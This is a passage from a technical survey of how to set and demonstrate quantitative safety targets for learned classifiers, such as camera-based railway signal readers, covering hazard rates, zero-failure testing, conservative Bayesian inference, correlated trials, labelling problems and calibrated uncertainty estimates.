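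At 10 frames per second, if 5% of frames had no output, independently of one another, the rule would force a stop about once every 90 hours. If the same 5% came in unbroken stretches of 20 seconds, perhaps because of low sun, the rule would force nine stops an hour. The proportion of frames without an output is the same in both cases, so an engineer also needs to know how long the gaps in output last.

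### An example from aviation

Pai derives a limit per image from a system requirement, using the example of a warning system for aircraft taxiing at an airport. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the pilots if they approach one. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor and allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour.

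A fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system failure down into combinations of component failures, assigns part of this allowance to the sign detector. After an adjustment for the length of a flight and the number of signs, the detector may fail at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per taxi operation. The taxiing speed, the braking distance and the pilots' reaction time give it 12 images in which to find a sign, and Pai requires detections in at least six of them. If misses are independent from image to image, the detector just meets this limit when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 10% to leave a margin, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ by the formula above.

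In this system, a missing output is as dangerous as a wrong one because the aircraft keeps going without an alert. Requiring fewer detections therefore reduces the risk from missed signs, but requiring fewer "green" readings makes the signal classifier more dangerous.

The derivation assumes that the camera works, that data arrives uncorrupted and in order, and that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign. It does not yet cover false alarms. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the model serves only to set requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated image sequences.

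That defence works only if the verification includes the target for the whole taxi operation. A network that missed one sign in ten in all 12 images would meet the 10% requirement per image, but the system would fail 500 times as often as allowed. The risk is greater with stricter targets. If a train needed seven "green" readings out of 12 to proceed, and errors in different images were independent, a network that misread 2.5% of images of red signals as green would meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. In practice, a dirty lens or a patch of fog could easily spoil seven images at once. Verification should therefore check the limit per approach, and a limit per image is mainly useful as a development target.

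### Whether hazard rates suit learned classifiers

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the existing framework can accommodate learned components. Analysts choose an integrity level according to the consequences of a failure and treat the control system as a black box, so it makes no difference whether the system contains AI. Learned models are statistical and some of their decisions will be wrong, so Braband and Schäbe change the accounting to include these errors in the limit on random failures.

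Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with a SIL 1 function. IEC 61508, the general standard on which many industries base their own, also states limits per demand, and for SIL 1 the probability of failure may be at most 0.1. They allot half of this to the hardware and half to the AI, then split the AI's 0.05 equally between misclassifications and the possibility that the training sample gave a misleading picture of the data. For SIL 4, the limit for hardware and AI together would be only 0.0001. The example has a single measured quantity with a known type of distribution, but they warn that even this leads to complex mathematics.

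Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, divide the safety case into two parts. The first shows in the usual way that the hardware and the program code meet the integrity level. They expect this to be easy for the code because it only evaluates a fairly simple formula. The second is a separate argument for the probabilities of the network's decisions.

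One objection is that a trained network's errors are systematic, not random. Aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software for similar reasons. Pai replies that the inputs arrive at random, which is also why U is meaningful for a deterministic classifier.

The reply is sound, but a classifier's hazard rate is less stable than a hardware component's. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority, points out that a classifier may become less accurate when a sensor ages, the tint of the windscreen changes or the railway introduces a new type of signal housing. The rate is therefore valid only for a stated operational profile, and someone has to check that the profile still applies.

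The rate also depends on which errors are dangerous given how the rest of the train responds. Boucault and colleagues imagine a train that brakes for trees and rocks but speeds up to get through smoke, so confusing a tree with a rock is harmless but mistaking either for smoke could be fatal. They think accuracy cannot yet be formally proved and assume that the safety case will be partly statistical, but they do not say how much testing it would need. Braband and Schäbe put the amount for SIL 4 at 3 × 10⁸ hours without failure.

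Researchers also disagree about the unit and the size of the target. The German project safe.trAIn, which studied driverless regional trains, chose a probability of failure on demand of 1%, so the system may miss one obstacle in a hundred. Zeller (2025) explains in *safe.trAIn* that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles and that the system should be as good as a driver overall. Thomas and Conrad contrast this with an earlier risk analysis, in which Braband and others arrived at SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected driving functions. According to a seminar abstract on the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) website, the choice of a target per demand led to controversy.

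The two kinds of target can be compared only if we know how often a train meets an obstacle. If it meets one every 10,000 hours, missing 1% of them gives 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 1 band. If it meets one every 100 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high for any SIL. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how often obstacles occur. The 1% target would be too lax for signals, because a train that meets two red signals an hour would misread one every 50 hours on average.

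Using the driver as a benchmark also raises difficulties. Thomas and Conrad report that a simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors per hour leads to comparatively high safety targets for perception. Yet a 2024 study they cite found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Thomas and Conrad conclude that the benchmark should be re-examined, and that better data could justify much lower targets if authorities and the public accept them.

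*Missing the Mark 2* (2024) examines whether hazard rates and integrity levels are still useful for AI in signalling, and still gives quantitative analysis a critical role. The larger gap is in showing that a classifier meets its numerical limit. Zeller notes that the standards contain no generally accepted method for this. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions, and they call for dedicated AI safety specifications.

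Braband and Schäbe (2020) suggest two ways to avoid needing a strict limit for the classifier. Developers can use AI only where errors have no critical consequences, or add a simpler conventional system that has the required integrity level and blocks dangerous decisions. Thomas and Conrad likewise expect a learned component alone to reach basic integrity or perhaps a low SIL, and the surrounding architecture to provide the rest. The invented train fits this pattern. If its barrier fails once in 1,000 times, the classifier may give 5 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe outputs per red signal, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is exactly where basic integrity begins.

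## Estimating average probabilities from tests and operation

A limit such as 5 × 10⁻⁹ unsafe outputs per red signal is useful only if someone can show that the classifier meets it. To do this, an assessor usually has the classifier read many signals, in a test or in service, and counts the unsafe and absent outputs. Their observed shares estimate U and A. Because chance affects every count, the assessor also reports an upper confidence limit, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the count.

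### From the operational profile to a count

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the operational profile, the software version and the unit of counting, such as one approach to a red signal.
2. Draw trials at random from the profile.
3. Establish what each signal really showed, without looking at the classifier's output.
4. Count unsafe outputs, safe-side errors and absent outputs separately.
5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for each rate.

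Wiesbrock (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* what happens if testers skip the second step. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the correct figure there is 90.7%. Both testers could have found it by weighting their results by the real shares of cats and dogs.

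Weighting also lets an assessor test rare situations more often than they occur. For example, half of the test could consist of red signals in fog, as long as the assessor multiplies the error rate in fog by the share of such signals in service. The shares have to be right, however. In the invented profile used earlier to define U, raising the share of foggy red signals from 2% to 4% nearly doubles U. Weighting can't make up for situations that the test leaves out.

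Wiesbrock builds such a profile for automatic train operation. The model lists properties of the track, the signals, the weather and nearby road users, and gives each combination a probability. An engineer enters only the overall share of each property and simple rules for how the properties depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Ideally, the engineer would keep splitting the combinations until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice, but considers a rough model better than none.

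The fourth step uses separate counts because a single figure can fail to show the dangerous errors, even if it weights errors by the loss they cause. Suppose an unsafe output has a loss of 1 and a safe-side error a loss of 0.1. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time and makes only unsafe errors has an average loss of 0.001 per signal, and so does one that is right 99% of the time and makes only safe-side errors. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, proved that in general, among classifiers with the same average loss, the one that is right most often is also the most likely to make the high-loss errors.

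Machine-learning developers usually estimate the generalization error, which is the expected error on new inputs. Pai proves that for a two-class classifier this equals the failure probability, if every error counts as one. Measured over all signals, it combines both types of error, but over red signals alone it is the rate of unsafe outputs.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the classifier gives an unsafe output with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gives none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to make this probability at most 5%:

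(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the same multiples for conventional software. Medical researchers call the 95% version the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if n is above 30 and none of the n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its probability is 3/n.

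For three limits on unsafe outputs per red signal, the rule gives:

| Limit | Failure-free red signals for 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 | 920,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million | 920 million |

The lowest limit is the one derived earlier for a train that relies on the classifier alone. Demonstrating it requires 600 million approaches to red signals, which would take the fleet of 1,000 trains in that example 60 years. The software is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long. With the independent barrier from the same example, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which the fleet could demonstrate in about three weeks. Simulation can supply 600 million approaches much faster, but the result applies to the simulated profile.

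The 95% means that if the true rate were p or higher, a failure-free test would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below p, although Ladkin explains it roughly this way. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from how probable each failure rate was before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two approaches differ by only one trial if all rates were equally probable beforehand. They can differ a great deal if the assessor has other evidence.

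If the test contains failures, the upper limit is the rate at which so few failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 5%. For small rates it is approximately a multiple of 1/n:

| Failures observed | Upper 95% limit | Trials needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |
| 20 | 29.1 / n | 291,000 |

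The classifier in the earlier example gave 20 unsafe outputs in 10,000 signals, so the estimate of U is 2.0 × 10⁻³, with a one-sided upper limit of about 2.9 × 10⁻³. These limits apply only if the assessor fixed the number of trials in advance. If a tester keeps testing until the result looks good enough, the actual confidence level is lower than the one in the table.

### Why A is easier to estimate

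The limit derived earlier for absent outputs was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per green signal. If the system gives no output at four of 40,000 green signals, the upper confidence limit is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is below that limit. One train passing eight green signals an hour would pass 40,000 in 5,000 hours, or one year of service. Collecting the equivalent evidence for unsafe outputs would take 1,000 trains 60 years.

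Absent outputs are common enough that a test can estimate their probability, A, and not only an upper limit on it. With 240 absent outputs in 10,000 signals, the estimate of A is 2.4% and the upper limit is about 2.7%. Counting them takes little or no labelling because the system can log them itself.

The remaining difficulty is that missing outputs tend to occur together. Low sun might cause most of a year's missing outputs within a few weeks, so a test in June could fail to capture them however many signals it included.

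### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually have some evidence before testing, such as simulation results, experience with similar systems, or a verified safety function that backs up the classifier. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor expresses the earlier evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior distribution.

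*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) uses this approach for a classifier with four classes. For each true class, it starts from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as having already seen each of the four possible outputs once. It then adds the test counts to these imaginary counts. The imaginary counts hardly matter when the test contains many errors, but when it contains no unsafe outputs, the posterior mean probability of an unsafe output is above zero only because of them.

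This is a problem in safety assessment, where zero failures is the result everyone hopes for. Zhao and colleagues warn that a complete prior, chosen because it is plausible or mathematically convenient, adds assumptions that nobody has justified and can make the conclusion too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. Suppose an assessor wants to show that a classifier gives unsafe outputs at fewer than 1 in 10,000 red signals:

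1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶, the developers' target.
2. Infinitely many priors agree with this statement, and the method considers all of them.
3. It finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. This prior puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁶, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁴, where the claim is false but a failure-free test is as likely as possible.
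4. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n failure-free red signals.

In the example, the result is:

confidence = 0.9 (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9 (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1 (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

The confidence is 90% before the test and rises to 95% after about 7,550 failure-free signals. The number needed depends strongly on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence in the target | Failure-free signals for 95% |
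|---|---|
| 90% | 7,550 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

An initial confidence of 50% requires almost the same number of tests as the zero-failure rule. Higher confidence reduces that number, but the reduction comes entirely from the assessor's belief. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor did not specify, but it accepts the stated 90% without checking it. That 90% may be hard to defend for a learned classifier, because nobody can verify its design in the conventional way.

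Zhao and colleagues applied the method to deaths caused by self-driving cars. In the US in 2013, human drivers had 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile. Under the zero-failure rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is initially 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

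A failure greatly increases the mileage the conservative method requires. To support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one fatality, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90% initial confidence.

No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the target. In the red-signal example, the assessor said nothing about rates below 10⁻⁶, so the worst prior assigns them zero probability.

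The worst prior also depends on the claim, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing one claim's worst prior for another leads to optimistic errors. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for a different claim, the probability that the software will handle the next m demands without failure. They allow beliefs about any number of ranges of the failure rate, and as the ranges become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. They stress that the method is conservative only relative to the beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

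### Two types of failure

The calculations so far use a single failure probability. Salako and Muhammad extend the method to two in their 2026 work on vehicle software. For a car's safety monitor, P is the probability of a needless intervention and Q is the probability of a missed one. They consider the claim that P + Q is at most b.

The assessor is confident to degree a that the total meets a stricter target, and also states how small the probabilities could possibly be. This floor can apply to the total alone or to P and Q separately. The log may or may not record the type of each failure. The four combinations give four theorems:

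| | Floor on the total only | Floors on P and Q separately |
|---|---|---|
| Log without failure types | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
| Log with failure types | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |

For any claim no stricter than the target, all four have the same form:

worst confidence = a·G / [a·G + (1 − a)·B]

G is the lowest probability of the observed log among classifiers that meet the target. B is the highest probability of the log among classifiers for which the claim is false. If the log contains k₁ needless and k₂ missed interventions in n classifications, its probability is P^k₁ · Q^k₂ · (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂). If the log contains only the total number of failures, k, its probability is (P + Q)^k · (1 − P − Q)^(n − k).

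Salako and Muhammad work through two scenarios in which the assessor is 90% confident in a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per classification, believes that neither P nor Q can be below 10⁻¹⁵, and needs 95% confidence in the claim.

In the scenario without failures, all four theorems require the same number of classifications, because the probability of a failure-free log depends only on P + Q. For a claim of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 69 million classifications, the same number as for the miles above.

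In the other scenario, the monitor fails once after a failure-free run of about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications has established 95% confidence. As described at the start, regaining that confidence takes about a thousand times as many additional classifications if the log records the failure type.

The difference arises because a failure can be stronger evidence against a good classifier when its type is known. After such a long run, the assessor can support a claim of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is only slightly weaker than the target. If the type is unknown, a classifier that just meets the target is almost as likely to have failed once as one that just misses the claim, so the failure is only weak evidence that the classifier misses the target. If the log records a needless intervention, the worst case is a good classifier that almost never makes this error, with P at 10⁻¹⁵, and whose failures are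 nearly all missed interventions. A bad classifier could make the observed error about 100,000 times as often, and the assessor needs many more successes to outweigh this factor.

Theorem 3 covers the extreme case. If only the total has a floor, a good classifier may have a P of exactly zero. Such a classifier could never have produced the needless intervention in the log, so G is zero, and so is the confidence. More successes only multiply the zero, so the assessor can never regain the lost confidence. This happens even if the assessor does not believe that P is zero but has not ruled it out.

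This seems to be a reason to state beliefs carefully rather than to reject a classifier after one failure. Few engineers would insist that one type of error might be impossible. Nobody can measure a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, but its exact value matters little. By the formula of Theorem 4, raising both floors a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², only reduces the additional classifications from about 1.4 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹².

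If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, an assessor can still make a cautious estimate of confidence. Salako and Muhammad prove that it is enough to calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the types and use the lowest. For example, two failures could be two needless interventions, two missed interventions, or one of each.

Their claim covers all errors. Since Q cannot exceed P + Q, the claim also puts an upper bound on the probability of unsafe errors, but this bound is far too loose if most errors are on the safe side. They say the analysis can be extended to separate measures for each type. The model has no category for absent outputs, so an assessor would have to add one or count those outputs separately.

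### Extrapolating from the scores

Another way to reduce testing is to use the classifier's scores as well as its errors. A test in which every red signal gets a high score for red is better evidence that failures are rare than a test in which many red signals are nearly misread, even if neither test contains a failure.

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) proposes a method for classifiers that choose between two classes by the sign of a score. Suppose positive scores mean "red" and the scores of red signals follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a red signal gets a negative score is then Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Testers only have to estimate μ and σ, which takes far fewer images than waiting for errors.

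Both values are uncertain, so Günther and Liggesmeyer replace μ with a lower confidence limit and σ with an upper one. They add the probability that one of these limits is wrong, and choose the confidence levels that make the total as small as possible. The resulting upper bound is only an estimate. In simulations with normally distributed scores, it was too low in about six of every million cases.

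In one simulation with 200 test points per class, the classifier misclassified six points (3.0%) of one class. The fitted distribution gave an estimate of 2.7%, with an upper bound of 7.3%. The ordinary 95% upper limit for six errors in 200 is about 5.8%, so the method had no advantage over counting here, although the two limits are defined differently. It could have an advantage for much rarer errors, when a test of realistic size contains none.

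But this is also where it is least reliable. Günther and Liggesmeyer tried it on breast cancer data with a classifier that separated malignant from benign samples. The scores of the malignant samples passed a test for normality. The classifier labelled 0.8% of these samples as benign, and the bound was 6.4%. The scores of the benign samples were not normally distributed. The classifier labelled 4.5% of these samples as malignant, and the bound was 7.5%. Günther and Liggesmeyer consider this second bound unreliable, even though it happened to be above the observed error rate. They do not say how close to normal the scores have to be.

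Estimates of very small probabilities depend on the far tail of the score distribution, which the test never reaches. Under a normal distribution, extrapolating to 5 × 10⁻⁹ requires a mean score 5.73 standard deviations above zero. Suppose that one red signal in 1,000 is in thick fog, and that the mean score for these signals is only 2 standard deviations above zero. The classifier misreads 2.3% of them, which adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate. The true rate is then about 4,500 times the extrapolated one. A sample of 1,000 images would contain one foggy signal on average and often none, so a normality test could easily miss the problem.

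A fitted distribution can help developers compare versions of a classifier or find situations with low scores. When it is used as evidence for a limit far below anything observed, it relies on an assumption about the tail in place of the missing data. Whether a single score can serve as a probability is a separate question of calibration.

### Dependent trials

All of these calculations, including the zero-failure rule, assume independent trials. Suppose a developer reports 30,000 images of red signals without an unsafe output and claims a limit of 10⁻⁴. If the images come from 600 approaches with 50 images each, and the images in an approach succeed or fail together, the test contains only 600 independent trials. The limit is then 3/600, or 5 × 10⁻³, which is 50 times higher.

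*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the cases in between. The model's parameters are the failure rate p and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. For small p, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes roughly 3 / [p(1 − λ)] failure-free trials. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes 300,000 trials instead of the 30,000 needed when trials are independent.

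In practice the assessor does not know λ. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a degree of doubt about independence, for example a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As failure-free trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

The extreme case where λ is 1 explains this counterintuitive fall. A system with this λ fails either always or never during a test. If its failure rate is 10⁻⁴, it passes a test of any length with a probability of 99.99%. A classifier with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and independent errors passes 3 million trials only 5% of the time. After a long enough run without failures, dependent errors therefore become the more likely explanation, even if they seemed unlikely at first. In practice, this could mean that the test cases were too easy or that the labels were wrong.

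Salako and Muhammad ran a similar check on their model with two failure types, for a claim of 10⁻² and a target of 10⁻⁴. Whenever the assessor had some doubt about independence, confidence again rose and then fell. It stayed close to the result for independent trials for longer when the assessor was more confident in both the target and independence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a run with a few failures can give more confidence than one with none, presumably because scattered failures suggest that the results are not strongly correlated.

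For a signal classifier, the simplest precaution is to count each approach to a signal as one trial and spread the trials over many signals, days and trains. Some dependence between trials will remain, for example when a scratched lens affects one train for a month, so a check like Salako and Zhao's is still needed.

### Differences between the test and service

Ladkin requires the inputs in the test and in future use to have identical distributions, and gives an example of how a small difference can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The records supplied to a customer usually contain no operation in this mode. If the combination occurs in the customer's system, the software will fail, even though its record is perfect and the inputs are nearly identical to the earlier ones.

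Hidden dependencies can have the same effect. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. A signal classifier might have learned to rely on something always present on the test line, such as the shape of a signal's mast.

A count also applies to only one version of the software. If developers retrain the classifier on the failures found in a test, they need to count again on new test data, because the new version has already been trained on some of the old data.

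Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an assessor can carry over from one version of a self-driving car to the next. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was just enough for the claim above. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's initial confidence in the target applied only to the old version. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to another city.

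### Wrong labels

The count of unsafe outputs depends on how reliably the assessor detects them. If the assessor notices each unsafe output with probability d, a test with none recorded gives an upper limit of 3/(n·d) instead of 3/n, which is twice as high when d = 0.5.

Classifier errors may be hardest to detect in the conditions where the classifier performs worst. For example, a person labelling a foggy image that the classifier misread may misread it too. Using the signalling system's record of what the signal showed would avoid this, provided the signalling system's clock agrees with the train's.

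Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, a test with 600 million red signals will contain about 60,000 apparent failures. At most a few of these can be real if the classifier is to meet its limit. Someone has to check each one without assuming that the classifier was right. Salako and Muhammad's model does not cover uncertain labels.

### Interventions that hide the outcome

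In service, the system or a human often acts before anyone can see whether a classification was right. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

Salako and Muhammad describe how to label such cases. The assessor defines in advance when an intervention is the correct output, for example whenever continuing as planned would violate a stated safety condition. The rule must not use the monitor's own score. If no intervention changed what happened next, the recorded data shows whether the condition was violated. If the monitor intervened, the assessor has to reconstruct from the earlier data what would have happened without it.

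Researchers have done this in simulation by recording runs without the monitor and replaying them with it. For real cars, they have modelled how the car would have continued and how other road users might have reacted. The result depends on the model, because one that assumes other drivers always brake in time would make correct interventions look unnecessary.

Leaving out cases with an intervention would be worse, since they include most of the dangerous situations. Counting only interventions by human drivers is no substitute either. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these interventions useful for planning tests but not as a basis for safety claims.

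Signal reading is easier in this respect, because the signal shows red or green whatever the train does. An intervention can still cut a trial short. If the driver brakes 300 metres before a red signal that the classifier has so far read as green, nobody knows whether it would have read the signal correctly in time. The assessor can run the classifier on recorded images from a complete approach to the same signal in similar conditions, or count the approach as unsafe, which can only make the estimate of U too high.

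## Estimating the probability of an unsafe output for a single input

A runtime monitor has to estimate u(x) when the signal's true class is unknown. Every method therefore relies on inputs whose true class is known and that resemble the current one, for example in their score or their distance from the training data.

At runtime, x can include only what the system observes. The invented profile used earlier to define U included the situation "red signal in fog", which specifies the signal's true colour. A monitor receives only a foggy image, so its estimate of u(x) also depends on how likely the signal is to be red.

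### From wrong to unsafe

Most methods estimate the probability that an output is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives an image accurate probabilities of 0.6 for green and 0.4 for red. The output "green" is then unsafe with a probability of 0.4. If the scores are swapped, the output "red" is also wrong with a probability of 0.4, but that error is safe, so u(x) is 0.

With more than two classes, u(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all the true classes that would make the output unsafe. Suppose a camera reads a speed-limit sign as 80, with these probabilities:

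| True limit | Probability | Effect of the output "80" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | safe-side error |
| 80 | 0.70 | correct |
| 50 | 0.07 | unsafe |
| 30 | 0.03 | unsafe |

The output is wrong with a probability of 0.30 and unsafe with a probability of 0.10. This calculation needs accurate probabilities for every class. It is not enough to check that the classifier is right 70% of the time when its highest score is 0.70, because the true sign could have a lower limit in all of the other 30% of cases.

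The probabilities also depend on how common each class is. Suppose developers adjusted the scores using a set of images in which half the signals were red, but only 10% of the signals on the line are red when the train approaches. If red signals look the same in the images and on the line, then by Bayes' theorem the odds of red should be divided by nine, so a probability of 0.09 becomes about 0.011. If the classifier is moved from a quiet line to a busy junction where red signals are more common, scores that were accurate on the quiet line would underestimate the probability of red.

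### Calibrated scores

The estimate that needs the least extra computation uses the scores the classifier already computes. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, 9% of the images with a score of 0.09 for red should show a red signal. To calibrate the scores, developers fit a correction on labelled images kept out of training. They assume that the relationship between scores and frequencies will be the same in service.

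*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher top score than misclassified ones. The score is therefore useful for ranking inputs even if its value is wrong. According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that a correction called temperature scaling reduces overconfidence.

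Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class values by a constant T before converting them to scores. If the raw value for green is 7 higher than the one for red, the score for red is 0.0009 without scaling and 0.029 with a T of 2. Developers choose the T that best fits the labelled images. With two classes, the correction never changes the images' ranking by score, so it cannot separate a misread image from a correctly read one with the same score.

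To check calibration, an assessor sorts the outputs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed share. Here is an invented test with 10,000 outputs of "green":

| Predicted probability of red | Outputs | Average prediction | Signal was red | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 9,000 | 0.0002 | 9 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 800 | 0.004 | 8 | 0.01 |
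| Above 0.01 | 200 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.15 |

Researchers usually summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |s_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, n the total number of outputs, s_b the average prediction in the bin and f_b the observed share. In the example, the expected calibration error is only 0.0022, or about 0.2%, even though unsafe outputs are five times as common as predicted in the first bin, which contains the outputs that a monitor would trust most. The error hardly reflects this because it measures absolute differences, and the predicted and observed shares in that bin are both small.

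Confirming a small probability also takes many test inputs. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that u(x) is at most 10⁻⁴ in one bin takes about 30,000 inputs in that bin without an unsafe output. If 1% of all inputs fall into the bin, the test takes about 3 million inputs in total. Every other bin with the same claim also requires about 30,000 inputs of its own.

A predicted probability of 10⁻⁶ for a single image is nearly always an extrapolation from higher values. A developer can avoid relying on it by using the scores only to rank inputs, then counting how many of the outputs the monitor would deliver are unsafe.

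### Disagreement between classifiers

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that perform the same task. Developers often build one by training several copies of a network from different random starting values, then run all of them on each image and average their scores. If five networks give red scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.60 and 0.03, the average is 0.134, even though four of the five scores are 0.03 or less.

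The proportion of networks that misread an image estimates the difficulty function θ(x), but at runtime the system can observe only whether the networks disagree. If fog makes all five networks read a red signal as green, they agree and the estimate of u(x) is close to zero. The average also needs calibrating on labelled data, like any other score.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested ensembles of six detectors that find cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. The ensembles were slightly worse calibrated than a single detector, with an expected calibration error of 9.1% instead of 8.6% for cameras and 16.0% instead of 15.5% for LiDAR, a laser scanner. They attribute this to merging the six networks' detections, which tends to lump neighbouring objects together in crowded scenes. A classifier that assigns one label to each image does not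 need this merging, so an ensemble might do better there.

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, combine disagreement with other signs of trouble. Their program, SPROUT, computes nine measures without access to the classifier's internal workings:

| Measure | What SPROUT calculates |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | how many feature values lie outside their usual range |
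| Maximum likelihood | the highest class score |
| Entropy | how evenly the scores are spread over the classes |
| Bayesian uncertainty | class probabilities from a simple model that treats features as independent |
| Combined uncertainty | whether a second classifier agrees, and how sure it is |
| Multi-combined uncertainty | the same, averaged over several other classifiers |
| Feature bagging | whether simple classifiers trained on different parts of the data agree |
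| Neighbour agreement | how many of the most similar data points the main classifier puts in the same class |
| Reconstruction loss | how badly a network trained to compress and restore normal inputs restores this one |

A random forest, a collection of decision trees, combines these values into a single prediction of whether the output can be trusted. Zoppi and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million examples for which they knew whether the classifier had been right.

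They also calculated how much each measure contributed to the forest's decisions. The measures that compare several classifiers accounted for 87%, while the highest score and the entropy together accounted for 6%. This suggests that other classifiers provide information that the scores lack. However, most of the 33 datasets were tables, such as records of network traffic or hard-disk failures, so the ranking may differ for camera images. Some measures also take a long time to compute, which could delay the output.

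SPROUT gives a yes-or-no verdict. To estimate u(x), a developer could calibrate the proportion of trees that vote against the output. The developer would also have to train the forest on examples labelled "unsafe" instead of "wrong". Unsafe outputs are rarer than wrong ones, so this would take more data.

### Distance from the training data

Many common networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs because they are piecewise linear functions. Far from the training data, their raw class values grow in proportion to the distance, and so does the difference between them. Zoppi and colleagues quote a finding that such networks almost always give high scores there. A separate check can measure how far an input is from the training data, on the assumption that the classifier makes more errors on distant inputs.

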